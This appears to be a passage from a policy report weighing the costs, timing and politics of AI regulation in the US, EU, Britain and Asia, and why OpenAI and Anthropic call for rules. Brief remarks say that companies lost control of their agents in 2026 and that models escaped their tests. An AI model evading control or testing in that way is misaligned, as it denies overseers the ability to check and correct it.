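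Regulation can also protect the largest companies from competition. Writing a safety framework takes roughly the same work whether a developer has ten million customers or ten thousand, so it uses a larger share of the smaller company's resources.

Differing state laws add to the burden. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, warned that inconsistent rules could drive some small services out of certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law.

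Finally, a country that slows its own developers may lose ground to others. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. An American rule that delayed each release by four months could erase that lead. Customers might then switch to foreign models that American regulators can't supervise, in which case the rule would reduce safety.

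The cost of an AI law depends largely on which companies it covers. California's SB 53 places most of its duties on a few frontier developers. The EU AI Act also regulates "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so it covers many ordinary businesses. Critics sometimes cite the cost of broad rules like the EU's to argue against narrow ones like California's.

### What compliance costs, and who pays

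The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates that compliance would cost a frontier developer about €1 million for a model the size of GPT-4, or 0.22% of a €457 million investment. The estimate assumes that the company would hire five extra people for at least three months to evaluate each model, pay outside evaluators and set up a system for documentation and quality control. The share falls to 0.07% for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations and rises to 1.34% for one trained with 10²⁴. These figures support the claim that fixed costs are a greater burden for smaller developers, although even the highest share is modest.

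The Future Society, a nonprofit campaigning for stricter rules, used the estimate to argue for them. The estimate was based on a draft of the Act that was stricter than the other versions under negotiation, but it did not account for delay or the work that companies were already doing. Its assumptions also look dated. At $3 each, the 200,000 GPU-hours that OpenAI used for one part of its safety testing for Astra would have cost $600,000.

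Rinehart (2025), a critic of regulation, also found a small cost. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* estimates that a developer would need 1,070 to 2,810 hours to comply with the RAISE Act in its first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $200 an hour, 2,810 hours would cost $562,000. Rinehart wrote for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, about a stricter version of the bill than the final law.

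Rinehart's method is weak, however. He had language models read the bill and estimate the hours compliance would take. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* reports his earlier test of the method, in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok acted as compliance officers and predicted "much higher compliance costs than the official sources". His article on the RAISE Act says that the models often came close to the official figures but put the ongoing costs higher. Neither account compares the models' estimates with what companies later spent.

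Estimates for ordinary businesses come from equally interested parties, apart from the two official ones.

| Estimate | Who produced it | Who would pay | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules | Frontier developers | About €0.8 million to €1.4 million per model |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 version | Rinehart, a critic, using language models | Frontier developers | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year |
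| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | European Commission, as cited by The Future Society | Companies that supply such systems | €20,000 to €30,000 for documentation, plus about €330,000 for quality management |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Germany's Federal Statistical Office, as cited in *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* | Companies that supply such systems | About $600,000 at the start and $100,000 a year |
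| California's AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions | Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill*, using language models | Businesses in general | $2 million to $6 million each over ten years |
| California's privacy, cybersecurity and automation rules | Crenshaw, for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby | Small businesses | Nearly $16,000 a year each |

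A start-up that sells recruitment software could struggle to pay $600,000, while a frontier developer would hardly notice the expense. The costs of rules for ordinary businesses therefore need more justification than the costs of transparency rules for frontier developers.

Delaying releases would make regulation much more expensive, even for frontier developers. If ten of them each released five models a year and paid $1.5 million per model, compliance would cost $75 million a year. The law would justify that cost if it cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.075 percentage points. If it also delayed every release by a month, at $83 million in lost revenue each, the total would be about $4.2 billion, and the law would have to cut the chance by more than four points. Nobody can measure those chances, and a developer's lost revenue is only a rough guide to what society loses.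 Still, the difference shows why disclosure is much easier to justify than a system of approval, which could delay releases.

### How other rules affected innovation

The best-known evidence that technology rules can suppress innovation comes from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. The economists Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

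Many of the apps that left the market had few users. But nobody can predict which new app will succeed, so a market with half as many new apps is likely to produce fewer successful ones. The study did not put a value on privacy, and some of the lost apps may have depended on the kind of data collection the law was meant to stop. The law also affected most of the market, so a comparison group is hard to find. Even so, the findings are a serious warning about rules that apply to every small company. They are less relevant to SB 53, because few small companies can train a frontier model.

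A study of French labour law is more relevant to the thresholds in AI laws. Many French employment rules apply only to companies with at least 50 employees. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen found that the share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below that size, and estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by about 5%. A company near the threshold has less to gain from a successful invention if the resulting growth brings new obligations. An AI developer is unlikely to turn down revenue at $490 million to avoid a few million dollars in costs, but it might stop a training run just short of 10²⁶ operations.

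Regulation can also make a product more attractive by making it easier to trust. In 1964, the US Congress extended financial disclosure rules to large companies whose shares traded outside the main exchanges. Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen compared these companies with listed ones that already had to disclose. From when the bill was proposed to when it took effect, shares in the most affected companies gained between 11.5% and 22.1% more than the comparison group. Investors apparently thought the information was worth more than it cost to produce.

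Those investors could use the new accounts to value a company, whereas a customer reading a safety framework can't easily tell whether the model is safe. The same effect in AI would probably require someone to verify what developers disclose. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. However, people who want regulation would not necessarily use AI more if they got it.

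### The argument that rules come too late

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT. The EU then "scrambled" to add provisions for generative models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Other laws have also lagged behind the technology. The table below assumes that a leading developer releases a major model every ten weeks, roughly the pace of OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026.

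| Duty | Law adopted | Duty or penalty applies | Releases in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks in California | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1 |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | 5 |
| Annual audits in Illinois | Mid-2026 | January 2028 | 8 |
| EU fines for model developers | Mid-2024 | August 2026 | 10 |
| EU duties for most high-risk systems | Mid-2024 | December 2027 | 17 |

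The attack on Hugging Face came about three weeks before the Commission could start fining model developers. Soares reports that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence".

Private agreements can set the standard before legislators do. CSIS finds that the heaviest state proposals failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". The first version of the RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but the requirement was dropped after what CSIS calls "fierce opposition". Legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. The White House accord could influence a federal law in the same way, because its signatories are writing their own standards for internal controls.

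A government with no frontier developer on its territory is in an even weaker position. Britain lost access to a model in September 2026 even though it has one of the world's best testing institutes.

These are good reasons to expect little from some laws, but a late rule isn't necessarily obsolete. New York's law will apply in 2027 to the models developers release that year. A duty to write and follow a safety plan can stay relevant through many generations of models, though compute thresholds and definitions of an incident become outdated much faster. Governments without a frontier developer can also act together. OpenAI and Anthropic answer the EU's questions because its market is so large, even though its only notable frontier company is Mistral.

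A single law is unlikely to both ruin AI companies and have no effect on what they do. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, defended it by saying that it "will not require many changes" from what the vast majority of AI companies already do. If he is right, the law costs little, and its main benefit is to stop companies from abandoning those practices later.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

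In the United States, the dispute over cost has become a dispute over pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) reported that Senator Ted Cruz was still interested in a moratorium that October.

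President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some broadband funding to states whose laws were "onerous". Alan Butler of EPIC, a privacy group, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In a policy statement proposed in July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission argued that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws. EPIC disputes the agency's authority too.

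Federal pressure can block or weaken state AI laws without a court ruling. In February 2026, a White House office wrote to a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill resembling SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the letter. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary. In May, Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a lighter one while suits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending.

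Congress returned to the issue in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would combine federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the ban could override the laws in California, New York and Illinois. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing it, including Fiefia, who later called three years "a lifetime in AI."

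The two sponsors introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. In return, developers would face stronger federal rules, including annual audits and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill defines a large developer mainly by its spending on AI, at least $1 billion over three years, so it would cover a well-funded start-up whose revenue is below California's $500 million threshold.

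These rules would have set a ceiling that states could not exceed. On 19 November, Trahan proposed turning them into a floor that overrides only weaker state laws. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours, for example, California could still require a report within 48. A floor lets states experiment, but companies would still have to follow different rules in different states. It could also be hard to tell which law is stronger, because a state might require faster reports but define incidents more narrowly than the federal government does.

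The existing differences between the three state laws seem manageable for frontier developers, since the laws share a definition of an incident and a company that meets New York's deadline usually meets California's too. Better examples of conflict come from other fields, such as the online safety laws Schruers mentions, which require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data they can use to do so. CCIA estimates that federal pre-emption would save the US government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that depends on CCIA's assumption that pre-emption would speed up AI adoption.

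Obernolte had not accepted Trahan's changes by 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year. Voters may want one sooner. Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll from the November elections in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

### What Europe delayed, and why Britain has no bill

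The EU gave ordinary businesses more time but kept its timetable for frontier developers. A package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026. The main practical reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready.

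The Omnibus did not postpone the duties of general-purpose model developers or the Commission's power to fine them from August 2026. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It delayed the rules that would burden the most companies, which makes sense on cost grounds, but people whom a recruitment or credit system treats unfairly must wait longer for the Act's protection.

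In Britain, Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but ministers then repeatedly delayed a bill. In early 2025, the press reported that they wanted to stay close to the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. They later favoured a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which gave it more opponents because the government and the creative industries were already fighting over that subject. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill.

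A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single AI regulator. It was concerned about severe risks to human rights, many of which come from everyday uses of AI in hiring, policing or public services. Such a bill would affect far more organisations than one limited to frontier developers, so the objections about cost would be strongest against it. Parliament could pass a short frontier bill first, though that would leave most of the committee's concerns for later.

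South Korea and Japan both regulate lightly. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, requires safety measures for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and puts duties on "high-impact" uses such as healthcare and lending. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 contains no fines. It lets the government investigate harmful uses and issue guidance, and otherwise relies on existing laws. South Korea's law is stricter on paper, but neither law would deter a large foreign developer through penalties alone.

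### Why OpenAI and Anthropic ask for regulation

OpenAI's position on regulation has changed several times. It advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS, but opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Anthropic has been more consistent. It endorsed SB 53 before the law passed and published its own proposal for legislators in 2025.

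One explanation is that the companies believe their own warnings. If so, they have good reason to want a law that makes their rivals spend as much on safety as they do. Both companies also lost control of their agents in the incidents of 2026.

The commercial explanation for AI companies' calls for regulation is that it would protect them from cheaper competitors. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group, told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many of the safety concerns are genuine but warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke of King's College London called it "very suspicious timing" that American companies asked to slow development just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting their prices. She thinks the companies have both safety concerns and commercial worries.

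The timing does not show whether a company asks for rules because it is worried about safety or about its market share, since both the danger and the competition grew in 2026. It would be easier to tell if Chinese competitors fell far behind while models continued to escape their tests, because a company worried about its market share would then lose interest in rules, while one worried about safety would keep asking for them.

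Who would pay for a rule is better evidence of why a company supports it. Anthropic's proposal applied only to the largest developers, which counts against the idea that it wants to shut out start-ups, but not against the idea that it wants to hold back large Chinese developers. OpenAI reportedly supports tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, which would hurt its competitors and cost it little. By contrast, its proposed change to SB 53 would have required it to monitor its own models during training, but OpenAI proposed it a month after the Hugging Face attack, when tougher rules were already likely.

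Companies also reveal their priorities in the details they negotiate. CSIS found that, in 2025, Anthropic's proposal was the only one of nine frameworks to leave out security measures such as protecting a model's weights. Anthropic's more recent draft bill would let the government halt a model only through a judge. A company could sincerely want regulation and still fear that officials would misuse it, particularly after the export-control order against Anthropic. But both choices would also leave Anthropic with fewer obligations or more protection.

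Political spending is harder to dismiss than public statements. AllMind's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that planned to spend millions against Bores for sponsoring the law. Brockman's donations are his own and do not prove what OpenAI wants, but they make it harder to trust the company's call for regulation. Anthropic did put money behind its stated position, giving $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation.

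Legislators can use the companies' support without deciding whether it is sincere. They can ask whether the companies would still back a rule if it let auditors publish findings the companies dislike, or required the companies to report on models they use only internally. Either provision would burden OpenAI and Anthropic without doing much to hold back their competitors.
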